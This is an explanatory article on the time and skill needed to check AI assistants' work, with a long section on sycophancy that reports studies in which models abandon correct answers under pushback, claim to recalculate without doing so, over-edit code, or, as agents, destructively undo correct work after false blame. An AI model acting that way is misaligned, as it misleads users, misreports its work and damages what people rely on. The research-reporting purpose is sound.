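# Who bears the burden of checking AI assistants that agree too readily and make things up

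## What checking an AI assistant's work involves

An AI assistant is a language model that people use to answer questions or do work, either in a chat window or as an agent that carries out a task with little supervision. Coding agents, for instance, edit files, run commands and then report what they did. Such tools often do in minutes what would take a person hours. They also make mistakes, and a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one, so someone has to check it or accept the consequences.

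Some of these mistakes are harder to deal with than slips of spelling or arithmetic. Sycophancy means moving an answer toward what the user believes or wants, at the expense of accuracy. A tenant who asks whether a lease allows early termination, and makes clear they hope it does, may get a yes that the lease does not support. Fabrication, often called hallucination, means stating invented facts, sources or results as if they were real. *Do Employees Double-Check AI?* (Chang-Chien, Shen and Perdana, 2026) describes an experiment designed around typical cases: made-up citations and misleading conclusions in a literature review. A user can expose an invented citation by looking it up, but this may not work for an over-agreeable answer, because every fact in it can be real and only the weighing wrong.

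In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) report a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and about three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked for mistakes at least some of the time.

### What counts as checking

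Checking means finding out whether an output is correct and fit for use. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) lists the standard methods: comparing the output with outside sources, asking an expert, and looking up the references. Among the university students interviewed for *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), one redid calculations and counts by hand after finding errors, another went back to the original sources, and a third ran the code to see what happened.

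An output can be correct but unfit for use, such as a market summary that is accurate but a year out of date. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, uses the term "release work" for the routines that make an output safe to send out. Its participants checked outputs partly out of mistrust, but also because someone outside the firm would hold them to the standards of their trade. One used AI as an aid but turned to Google for research.

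Checking takes time, mental effort and skill, which together make up the verification burden, whoever supplies them. Skill is the easiest to overlook. In the student survey, 91.6% endorsed verification, yet the students reported less growth in their ability to evaluate whether an output was accurate. A person can follow the steps of checking and still be unable to judge the result. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI study materials in a university course, calls the expertise and effort a learner must supply "judgement burden" and argues that it is regressive. To check an explanation, a student needs some knowledge of the subject, and weaker students have less of it. Checking also takes time and confidence, and a paid job or a long commute leaves a student with less of both. A strong student might check a page of AI text at a glance, while a weaker one either learns the error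 or discards the page.

*Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a commentary on AI in scientific research, uses "verification debt" for the checking that piles up when people build on AI output before examining it properly. The debt exists even if the output is entirely right, because nobody yet has full grounds for relying on it. A check that finds nothing wrong therefore still takes effort, and it gives people more reason to rely on the output.

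### Gross and net time saved

Gross and net time saved are easy to confuse. Gross time saved is the time saved in producing an output, before subtracting the time spent checking and repairing it. Net time saved is what remains after subtracting the time spent on prompting, waiting, checking and repair.

Take an illustrative case, with numbers chosen for simplicity. A task takes a person 20 minutes by hand. An AI assistant generates a version in 5 minutes, and the person then spends 15 minutes checking it:

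- gross time saved: 20 − 5 = 15 minutes
- net time saved: 20 − 5 − 15 = 0 minutes

*Examining University Students' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) Verification Intention* (2026) lists extra reading, comparing sources, checking references and consulting other people as burdens on the person who checks. The 15 minutes of checking might go on any of these. If 5 minutes were enough, the net saving would be 10 minutes. If the full check turned up an error that took another 10 minutes to repair and recheck, using the assistant would have taken 10 minutes longer than writing without it. The definitions don't establish which of these cases is typical.

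*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), which models the choice mathematically, counts the effort of verification only when a worker hands a task to AI and treats verification as unnecessary in work before AI. This simplifies the mathematics, but people do reread their own drafts. A fair comparison has to include that rereading in the original 20 minutes, or it will attribute to AI some checking that would have happened anyway. The comparison can also overstate the time the AI version takes if the user does something useful during the 5 minutes of generation.

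### Why checking differs from making

The writer of a briefing usually knows when it is done, or at least good enough. Checking it has no obvious stopping point, because the checker does not know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what form it would take. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech who studies how people work with automated decision aids, builds on this contrast in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026). Feigh links the term "verification burden" to a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems, and divides the burden into mental effort, time and motivation.

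The mental effort of checking lies in deciding what to check and how, with few clues about where to look. Feigh compares an AI assistant to a very fast, polished intern who presents good and bad work with equal confidence. Older findings from psychology suggest why such work is hard to check. A meta-analysis of 86 studies found that people remember what they produced better than what they only read, so a checker starts out knowing the material less well than an author would. Text that reads easily also seems more credible. Inspectors, such as airport security screeners, are more likely to miss a rare problem than a common one because they easily conclude that a rare threat is not there. Checking takes more effort when the AI assistant produces work that the user could not have produced and cannot properly evaluate.

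The time burden comes from correcting the errors a check finds and then rechecking the work. Feigh cites research on AI-generated suggestions in which the more work a fix required, the less likely people were to make it, even when they had identified the mistake. Some errors therefore survive after someone has seen them.

Checking can also be less motivating than making something, because an hour of it may show only that nothing was wrong, with no visible progress. If the assistant is usually right, checking begins to feel pointless and people gradually become less vigilant. They can therefore be more likely to miss the errors that a more reliable assistant still makes, but there are fewer of these, so the total harm may well still fall.

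The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this in control rooms and cockpits, long before language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) points out that a plant installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to monitor whether it is working properly. The paper cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. It also reports a study in which a system performed worse with computer aid than without it, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload. The half-hour limit applies less directly to a person reading a finished document at their own pace, but people checking AI assistants still face the problem of judging a machine that outperforms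 them, and this gets worse as the assistants improve.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) sorts tasks partly by how far software can test the result. A programmer with a good test suite can let an agent run the tests and correct its own failures, which reduces the human effort. A standard report has no such test, so a person must read it, and in the paper's model the amount of reading grows in proportion to the size of the task. Even with perfect tests, a person must still specify what they want, because a test can show that an answer is wrong without showing what the right one would be.

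*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theoretical paper on how companies buy and combine AI services, argues that agents often lower the cost of assembling professional work more than the cost of defending it, and that a non-expert may be unable to tell whether the work is correct even after using it. But according to the paper, better tools should shrink the problem where checking is hard only because nobody has invested in tools for it.

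Studies of office work have found productivity gains from generative AI, while a 2025 trial found that experienced programmers took longer when they used it. Feigh concludes that no universal "tax" for verification has been established. The contrast between making and checking explains why the burden exists, but its size depends on the task, the tool and the person.

### Responsibility without authority

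Even a competent checker can be in a bad position. In *Cognitive Technologies*, David Woods (1985) examined an imaginary "computer consultant" of the kind companies were then under pressure to build. The machine controls the session, prompts the user for data, and offers a solution, which the user accepts or overrides. The user is responsible for the outcome and, in principle, has the authority to reject the solution.

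Woods doubted that users had this authority in practice. A user who can only accept or reject the machine's answers may start rejecting everything, finding or inventing reasons to call the machine unreliable. Or the user may accept everything, because the penalty for wrongly overruling the machine is too high. Woods called this the responsibility/authority double-bind, in which the machine has the authority in practice but the human keeps the responsibility. People who refer a problem to a human specialist generally avoid the bind because they hand over both.

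Woods also asked how well people can tell correct machine solutions from incorrect ones, and answered that very little was known. The paper distinguishes two factors that determine this: the person's ability to tell right output from wrong, and how much evidence the person demands before accepting or rejecting it, given the consequences of each kind of error. A hurried expert and a patient novice can therefore miss the same error for different reasons, and training would help only the novice.

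Woods noted that one plausible way to filter a machine's solutions is to solve the problem independently and compare. An AI assistant's user who does this saves no time. But looking only at the parts the machine left unfinished can be just as slow. Woods quotes an account of a chip designer whose layout program finishes all but five wires. The designer does not know why the program placed things as it did, or why it could not handle the rest, and has to rethink the entire problem from the beginning.

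Present-day AI assistants ease Woods's problem somewhat, because a user can question an answer, ask for another version or edit the text directly, none of which Woods's imaginary consultant allowed. Doing so takes time, however, and the user is still responsible for the result. A software engineer interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) described going through results line by line because "I'm accountable for it", and having to work harder with AI than before. Workers in the Kenyan and Nigerian businesses also treated accountability as something they could not hand over, even when AI had contributed to the analysis. Interviews like these cannot show how common the experience is, but they do show that Woods's problem has persisted since the expert systems of the 1980s.

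### Who checks, and who pays when nobody does

In the 20-minute example, the user could also skip the check, keep all 15 minutes and pass the draft on. The user's timesheet would look the same whether or not the draft was sound. If the draft is sound, nobody loses anything. If it is not, the result is a missed error, meaning one that passes the user's check, or that nobody checked for, and that reaches someone else or causes harm.

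The next person to check the work is often a colleague or reviewer. *AI Debt* (2026) lists judges, teachers, reviewers, managers, clients, colleagues and administrative staff among those who end up checking, correcting or rejecting poor AI output that its sender did not verify. The paper describes this as a debt, with principal and interest, and mainly argues that the person who incurs it is often not the one who repays it. This argument is conceptual, and measurement is needed to establish how often this happens and how many hours of work it shifts to others.

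Errors can also affect people who had no part in producing the work and may not know that AI was involved. They may be harmed or spend money on something defective, and they seldom have any say in whether anyone checks the work. A paying client can be in much the same position. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, describe how the consulting firm Deloitte Australia formally apologized after multiple AI-generated errors were found in a A$440,000 report for the federal government.

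The company that supplies an AI assistant never sees most of the work, but it affects how much checking everyone else must do, because it influences how often the assistant errs and how easy the errors are to find. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the builders of AI systems, the organizations that deploy them and the users should share oversight, which now falls almost entirely on users. Industry guidelines and on-screen messages tell people to check for mistakes, but in their judgment the mechanisms people need to do this effectively are virtually absent. Theirs is a position paper and does not measure anyone's share of the work. Still, a notice telling users to double-check costs a supplier almost nothing, while following it could take up all 15 minutes that the user in the example had saved.

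## How agreeable answers make simple checks unreliable

The quickest way to check an AI assistant's work is to ask the assistant. A user pastes in some code and types "is this right?", or reads a doubtful answer and types "are you sure?" Asking takes a few seconds, while reading the code or looking up the sources may take an hour. But the reply can depend on what the user seems to believe or hope, as well as on the work.

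Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* that not every change of answer is sycophancy. An assistant is doing its job when it revises an answer because the user supplied new evidence, but not when it drops a sound answer only because the user typed "are you sure?"

### What an approval is worth

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a user's code is right with probability 0.7, and that the assistant approves right code 95% of the time. The value of an approval then depends on how often the assistant also approves wrong code. If *w* stands for that rate, Bayes' rule gives:

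P(right, given approval) = (0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × *w*)

| | Agreeable assistant (*w* = 0.6) | Stricter assistant (*w* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs approved, out of 300 in every 1,000 | 180 | 30 |
| Chance the code is right after an approval | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Chance the code is right after an objection | 0.23 | 0.11 |

The agreeable assistant's approval raises the user's confidence that a program is correct from 70% to 79%, which is probably not enough to justify skipping a proper check on anything important. Its objections are still worth taking seriously, but it objects to only 40% of the wrong programs.

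Asking the agreeable assistant to check again is of limited help. Even if each approval were independent evidence, it would take five from that assistant to match one from the stricter assistant. The approvals are unlikely to be independent, because the same model is reading the same code with the same hints about what the user wants. Because both assistants approve 95% of good code and differ only on faulty code, the user also can't tell them apart by testing them on code known to be good.

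Leading questions can make *w* very high. Fahad, Asif and Tawhid (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*, asked two small open models to look for "code smells", design flaws that make a program hard to maintain even if it runs. They submitted the same code with a neutral request and with three leading ones, in which the user expressed total confidence that the code was clean, said that it followed good design principles, or said that an automatic checking tool had found no problems. The models' judgments changed in up to 72% of cases.

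That figure overstates the damage. It comes from a flaw for which one model called every sample clean under all three leading prompts. Most of the samples were clean, so most of those changes must have replaced a false alarm with a correct answer. A better measure is the share of flawed code that a model still caught. For classes that try to do too much, the model specialized in code caught only 3% of the flawed samples after the claim about the checking tool, a *w* of 0.97. When the prompt labeled the user's claim as unverified and made the model list evidence from the code before judging, it caught 56%, a large improvement that still leaves *w* at 0.44.

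These numbers are only a limited guide to how current assistants respond to ordinary users. The models tested had only 7 and 8 billion parameters and were old by 2026. Each leading prompt also told the model which rating to give, so some of the effect may be ordinary instruction-following. A user who asks "this looks fine, right?" puts less pressure on the model than those prompts did.

### Why training can reward agreement

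Developers usually tune an assistant with human feedback, training it to give more of the kinds of answers that people preferred when comparing or rating them. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the best-known early study of the side effects, by Sharma and colleagues. That study found that assistants trained this way often agreed with a user's stated view, endorsed weak arguments and gave up correct answers when challenged. It also found that the preference data can reward such behavior. A rater who does not know an answer is wrong may well prefer it for being agreeable.

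In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, because the update had made it excessively sycophantic. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, *Invisible Saboteurs*, 2025).

Nobody has yet shown that any training method removes sycophancy. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, point to recent work in which even carefully filtered training data produced sycophantic models. Intervening inside a trained model has had modest success so far. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that, in one small open model, removing an internal direction associated with giving in to pushback cut the rate of changed answers by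 roughly 27%.

### Asking "are you sure?"

Challenging an assistant's answer would be a good check if it made the assistant drop wrong answers and keep right ones, but how reliably this happens varies a great deal between models. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with about 760,000 replayed exchanges. Each replay contained a question, the answer already given and one line of pushback, after which the model was asked to answer again. A matching replay left out the pushback to isolate its effect.

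Six of the models also did arithmetic problems with known answers, so it is possible to tell when a model was correcting a wrong answer and when it was abandoning a right one. After a mild challenge that did not propose another answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 65 percentage points more likely to give up its wrong answers than its right ones. It mostly did this by redoing the calculation. Without pushback, 15% of its replies showed numerical work, compared with 70% to 91% under most of the civil forms of pushback. The great majority of the reworked replies ended up correct.

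When the user stated the opposite answer with fair confidence, Claude Haiku 4.5, unlike Sonnet, abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by about 16 points. A retraction from Haiku was therefore, if anything, weak evidence that the original answer had been right, while a retraction from Sonnet was good evidence of a mistake. On one problem, Haiku worked through 54 rounds of a calculation and reached an answer on the correct side. When the user pushed back, it said it was recalculating, but it showed no recalculation and gave a wrong value.

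So looking for visible work in the second reply helps, but it isn't a safe test either. When Huang and Zhang planted a derivation with one corrupted step in Sonnet's earlier answer, Sonnet corrected the error in only 57% of replies under one challenge and 38% under another.

The wording of the pushback also matters. On a separate set of moral questions, the models that shifted most when a user stated an opposing opinion were not the ones that shifted most when a user merely disputed the answer, and the two rankings were almost unrelated. A user who knows how an assistant responds to "I think it's the other one" can therefore infer little about how it responds to "are you sure?" Nine of the eleven models ran with extended reasoning off or at its minimum, so they may do better with more time to reason before replying.

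Resistance to pressure can also be misleading, because an assistant that stands by its approval when challenged may have been approving nearly everything. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two older OpenAI models and found that GPT-4.1 gave in to pressure less often than o3, in 13% of cases against 18%. But GPT-4.1 started with a truth-bias (a tendency to accept claims as true) of 92.5%, which left it little room to become more agreeable. The pattern was weak across the study's other models.

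Checking an answer by questioning it takes skill, as other checks do. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* points out that a user who doubts a correct answer is poorly placed to notice that the assistant was wrong to retract it. The user then has two conflicting answers and no better way than before to choose between them.

### When an agent acts on the doubt

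When a user questions a correct answer in a chat, the assistant may wrongly retract it, but the user can ignore the retraction. A coding agent may respond to the same kind of question by changing files, deleting settings or undoing a repair, so asking it a question to check its work can cause harm.

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, built 365 tasks to measure how agents respond when correct work is falsely blamed for a problem. In each scored run, the agent starts from verifiably correct work, either inherited with saved evidence or completed earlier in the same session. A message or something in the project's files then falsely blames that work for a later problem. The researchers scored the harm by running a fixed set of later events against whatever the agent left behind. In one task, a manager blames an approved security certificate for a website fault.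 GPT-5.6 Sol removed the certificate even though it had identified that no replacement existed and that removal would disable the site's secure connection. Three other models kept the certificate and asked for the provider to verify it.

Across 14 models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the share of runs in which the agent damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60% for MiniMax M2.7. The weaker models mostly accepted the blame and then made the harmful change. The stronger models failed less often, but a larger share of their failures came after they had found and cited the evidence supporting the existing work. Someone who checks an agent only by reading its explanation can therefore miss the damage, because the explanation can be sound while the action contradicts it.

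A user is most likely to ask "are you sure?" just after the agent has finished. Thirteen of the 14 models made slightly less use of the available evidence when defending work they had just completed than when defending inherited work, although the average harm was about the same.

Mao and colleagues designed the tasks so that the agent could not determine whether the accusation was true from anything it could inspect. The right response was always to leave the work alone and ask for more evidence. Real complaints are often justified, and an agent that never acted on them would be useless. The 12.5% to 60% range therefore does not estimate how often agents ruin good work in practice. The failures seem fixable to a fair degree. In tests on two of the models, a rule requiring new, checkable evidence before reversing verified work cut the share of damaging runs from 42% to 13%. Blocking irreversible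 actions when the transcript showed warning signs cut it to 11%.

An agent can also do too much when no one has accused it of anything. Jiang and colleagues asked five models to refactor 60 small programs, that is, to improve the structure of the code without changing what it does. Most of the programs were clean reference solutions to standard problems. A simulated user then kept asking for more, up to ten times in all, without naming anything to improve. Most of the measurable gain in quality came in the first round, yet the agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns. On the short programs, the average amount of code an agent rewrote before first declining to edit ranged from about 8 to 31 times the size of the original.

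The declining did not last, either. Claude Opus 4.8 was the quickest to stop on the short programs, after about three turns on average, and then did the most editing of any model once the requests continued. On the longer programs it edited in 72% of the turns in which its messages appeared to say that no change was needed. (The researchers found those messages by keyword, so some of them may be false matches.)

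Some of this may not be sycophancy. The simulated user asked for changes ten times, and Jiang and colleagues describe it as deliberately demanding. An agent could reasonably conclude that a person who keeps asking wants something different. Still, "can you improve this?" is an unreliable quick test of whether work is finished. The agent will probably find something to change, so its edits are poor evidence that the code needed them, and somebody has to review them.

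### How agreeable current models are

Pulipaka and colleagues made the most detailed recent measurements, testing eight models in conversations of five user messages and five replies. Another language model played the user, who might repeat a demand, cite personal experience or push back gently. An automatic judge scored each conversation and counted any concession to the user that the evidence did not support as a failure, even a single clause.

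In the 390 scenarios that tested for sycophancy, Grok 4.6 failed 26% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 27%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 42%, GLM 5.3 55% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 64%. About a third of the failures were severe. The researchers chose difficult scenarios, keeping ones that a test model had failed when possible, so failure rates should be lower in ordinary conversations. Failures were least common in science and technology and most common in questions about family and friends.

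In the study, 94% of the failures came after the first reply, as the user kept pressing. Asking for a check in a new conversation, where no pressure has built up, may therefore help, although the study did not test this. A standing instruction to put accuracy first reduced the failure rate from 27% to 3% for GPT-6 Astra and from 64% to 7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The instruction also made the models colder toward users who had shared something personal, but that is a small drawback for someone who wants a spreadsheet checked.

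*CheatBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that game their tasks, includes a simpler measure in which a model gives a probability forecast to a user who either believes or doubts that the event will happen. Forecasts from three models, including Claude Opus 5, moved only 1% to 7% of the available distance toward a believer's view but 22% to 34% toward a skeptic's. A DeepSeek model's forecasts moved about half the distance in either direction. The seven forecasts were chosen because earlier models had shifted on them, so the results show that the failure exists but not how common it is. They also show that a user's doubt can sway a model much more than a user's enthusiasm does.

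Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard requests for advice to 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Every model gave more reasons for the user's stated inclination than against it. Since 2024, newer models have not been clearly more or less one-sided than older ones.

### Whether users see through it

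Bo and colleagues studied novices who relied on an agreeable assistant to find errors. They recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning and gave each two faulty programs to repair, with four planted errors per program. Each student had 10 to 15 minutes per program and used a different chatbot for each. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received the same information about the student's misconceptions, but one had instructions to be sycophantic, which the students did not know.

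Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. They asked the two chatbots mistaken questions at similar rates and relied on them to a similar degree. But the chatbots' advice differed, and students followed unhelpful advice in 47% of interactions with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% with the other.

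Seventeen of the 24 students described no difference in agreeableness between the two chatbots, and on average the group rated them equally helpful and reliable. Some blamed themselves for asking poor questions. The students did rate the sycophantic chatbot lower for suggesting alternatives and thought their program had improved less with it, but they did not connect this to its habit of agreeing. In interviews, some said they had tried asking everyday chatbots "are you sure?" and found it futile.

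The study is small, and its sycophantic chatbot was designed to be agreeable, so we can't infer much about ordinary products from the size of the gap. The pilot sessions may be more useful. When students asked an open question such as "tell me what's wrong with the code", the two chatbots behaved much alike. The sycophantic one needed a belief to agree with, so users give it less to agree with when they ask for faults without first offering a theory.

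The best evidence against the most pessimistic interpretation comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's main experiment. About 1,500 people in the United States each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to invest, how much to give to a stranger or what a company would earn. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without AI, after chatting for a few minutes with an ordinary assistant, or after chatting with a deliberately more sycophantic one.

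The ordinary assistant was measurably sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised favoring the user's inclination. Yet it narrowed the gap between users who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap's size without AI. An earlier version of the paper by Conlon and Schwardmann calls this depolarization. They surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that the gap would widen, as it should have if people took the assistant's answers at face value. Accuracy also rose slightly in tasks with a correct answer. With the more sycophantic assistant, the gap barely narrowed, so agreeableness did harm by canceling the benefit of the advice. Users rated that version as slightly less useful and less enjoyable.

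Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people expect some flattery and allow for it, while still picking up the facts and counterarguments that the assistant mentions. This is plausible, and it fits their finding that people who used AI at least weekly benefited more. Bo and colleagues also found that sycophancy did less harm to the beliefs of students who used chatbots often. Personal matters may be different. A study in *Science*, described by Stanford (2026), found that people who got agreeable advice about conflicts with others became more convinced that they were right, and still preferred the agreeable AI.

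A user who allows for flattery avoids false confidence but does not recover the missing information. In the earlier example, a user who understands the agreeable assistant perfectly will put the chance that approved code is correct at 79%, not 96%. That still leaves a 21% chance that the code is wrong, and to reduce it the user needs a test, a source or a person who can read the code.

### Extra checking time

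None of these studies measured whether sycophancy takes up users' time. The benchmarks involve no human users. They count unsupported concessions, damaged files and needless edits, but not the time a person would spend finding or repairing them. Bo and colleagues observed people but fixed the length of the sessions, so a worse assistant could affect only the results. Conlon and Schwardmann limited each chat to four minutes and measured decisions.

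An experiment to measure the extra time would have to randomly assign people to more or less agreeable assistants, let them work until they were satisfied, and record both how long they took and how many errors remained. Both measures are necessary because an agreeable assistant could either lengthen or shorten the time spent checking. Users who distrust its approval may check everything again by hand, while those who trust it may stop sooner and miss more errors.

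## When people check, what they miss, and how their habits can reward agreement

An over-agreeable or invented answer does little harm if the user catches it. To catch it, the user has to doubt the answer, look into it, find the error and act on what they found. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on the AI advisors that organizations offer to customers, patients, students and staff, and divides this sequence into three parts. Skepticism means recognizing that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification means checking it against another source, though a person can do this and still miss the error. Reliance means that the answer affects what the person decides.

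People can be skeptical and still rely on an answer. The review describes an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which a message discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims. Liu and colleagues planted misinformation in a chatbot's replies and found that some users accepted it despite visibly hesitating. Users also sometimes reject a good answer without checking it.

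Researchers have mostly measured reliance. All 18 studies in the review's main table examine reliance, while six examine verification and two examine skepticism. So when a warning or a new interface changes people's decisions, it is often unclear whether they checked more or followed the AI less. Following the AI less doesn't help if people reject good and bad answers alike. In a study of 400 people, Bo, Wan and Anderson tested three ways of discouraging overreliance. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not make people better at relying on the AI when it was right and not when it was wrong.

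Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while links to sources reduced reliance on incorrect ones. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete. A standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail worked better, and helped them detect errors in three kinds of task.

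### How often people say they check

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people between December 2024 and January 2025, 65% of them in Germany and 29% in Switzerland. Among those who used AI assistants, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% selectively and 11% never. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 282 AI users in Kenya and 129 in Nigeria, and 84.6% reported cross-checking answers against outside sources.

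The second figure counts anyone who named an outside source they use for checking, however rarely they use it. It is therefore comparable to the 89% in the German and Swiss survey who check always or selectively, not to the 38%, and the two surveys roughly agree. Neither survey measured what share of answers people check, or how well they check them. Most of the Kenyan and Nigerian users named only one kind of source, usually Google.

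Both samples probably lean toward careful users. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email. Oyemike and colleagues recruited through social media and professional networks. Of their respondents, 95% were under 35 and most were university-educated.

People may also overstate their checking. Oyemike and colleagues warn that respondents may misremember what they did or want to appear careful. Some of the German-speaking respondents contradicted themselves, saying both that they always verified the output and that they accepted AI summaries uncritically. The survey had shown them an example of a hallucination, which may have made some of them warier than usual. Ryser and colleagues also cite two larger surveys in which people reported much less checking. In one, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying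 its accuracy. In the other, by the consulting firm EY, fewer than a third of users said they regularly verified it. These are self-reports too, so much of the difference must come from the wording of the questions and the choice of respondents.

Still, people's own accounts of their checking are somewhat informative. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* presents a questionnaire on how critically people use AI, developed through six studies with 1,341 participants in total. In the last study, people with higher scores checked more often and in more ways, and were better at judging whether a chatbot's claims were true.

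In Kenya and Nigeria, 91.5% of users who complained of wrong, misleading or unsourced answers said they cross-checked, compared with 80.8% of other users. Bad experiences may have taught them to check, or checking may have shown them how often the answers were bad. Users with slow or unreliable internet reported slightly less checking than others. That difference could be due to chance, or to the difficulty of looking things up on a poor connection.

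### Checks that find nothing

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people each work with a coding agent on six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail and a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions included a plain warning that passing the tests did not guarantee the code met every requirement.

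Participants found and fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, and their average confidence was almost as high when they missed the defect as when they caught it. Many had tried to check, but some ran general tests that could not have exposed the defect, and some saw evidence of it and misread it.

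Self-described advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, although only seven participants were advanced and six were beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The 10.8 minutes includes time spent fixing the defect, so the difference overstates how much more closely they read.

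Some kinds of error are also much harder to see than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to review greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had actually prepared the figures by hand to control the errors. Reviewers caught 82% of errors such as mistyped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required applying the rules for what counted as a valid figure. A small bonus for the most accurate reviewers made no difference, which suggests that many missed errors because they lacked understanding, not effort.

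### Relaxing when the assistant is usually right

Dissanayake and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular AI users about times they had stopped paying attention. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another became more careful after an assistant cited an article that did not exist.

The programming experiment suggests that this alertness may not last. Participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference is large but uncertain, because the 11 cases came from only six people. Dissanayake and colleagues also found that, overall, participants caught almost the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

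Beck and colleagues found no sign that reviewers relaxed after seeing correct answers. The first three AI figures were all correct for half of the reviewers and all wrong for the other half, but this had no effect on how well either group judged the remaining seven. Three correct answers may be too few to make anyone complacent.

The evidence from longer use of automation is stronger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies of aviation and monitoring found that people miss problems that an automated system doesn't flag, and that they act on its incorrect advice. Rare problems, such as the threats airport screeners look for, are especially easy to miss.

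It is partly reasonable for users to miss rare errors. Suppose a user notices something odd in an answer, and that oddity is nine times as common in wrong answers as in right ones. If one answer in ten is wrong, this answer is as likely to be wrong as right. If only one in a hundred is wrong, the odds are 11 to 1 that it is right. A user who has learned that the assistant is reliable will sensibly ignore clues that would once have prompted a check, and will miss some real errors.

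This is little reassurance when a rare error is serious. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people are least prepared for the rare situations in which oversight matters most, because overseeing a machine erodes the skills needed to oversee it. We can't judge the size of this problem from the two experiments above, because errors were common in both. The agent's code was defective in two-thirds of the programming tasks, and four of the last seven emissions figures were wrong. Users have far less reason to stay alert when an assistant errs once in a hundred answers.

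### Errors that are laborious to fix

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to object. Half of the reviewers only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right value. Those who had to enter the value objected less often and let more errors through, but they also raised fewer false objections, so their overall accuracy was about the same or very slightly better. The extra work seems to have discouraged both correct and mistaken objections. The experiment cannot show whether people noticed errors and let them pass or just looked less carefully.

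People sometimes choose to leave an error alone. *OmniScribble* (2026) describes an AI tool that helps people animate sketches. The eight people who tested it accepted most of the AI's proposals immediately, but five of them corrected something at least once. They fixed small errors in position by hand because asking the AI to try again could destroy parts that were already good. They accepted an imperfect result when fixing it did not seem worth the trouble.

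Attitudes and training also affect how many errors people catch. The reviewers who were more skeptical of AI caught more of the errors in the emissions figures, but they also rejected more correct figures. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy, with members of the public on a task with AI advice. The cadets followed wrong advice at a rate of 3.9%, compared with 9.0% for the public. Any single figure for how many errors people miss therefore depends a good deal on the checker and the task.

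### Why selective checking can favor agreement

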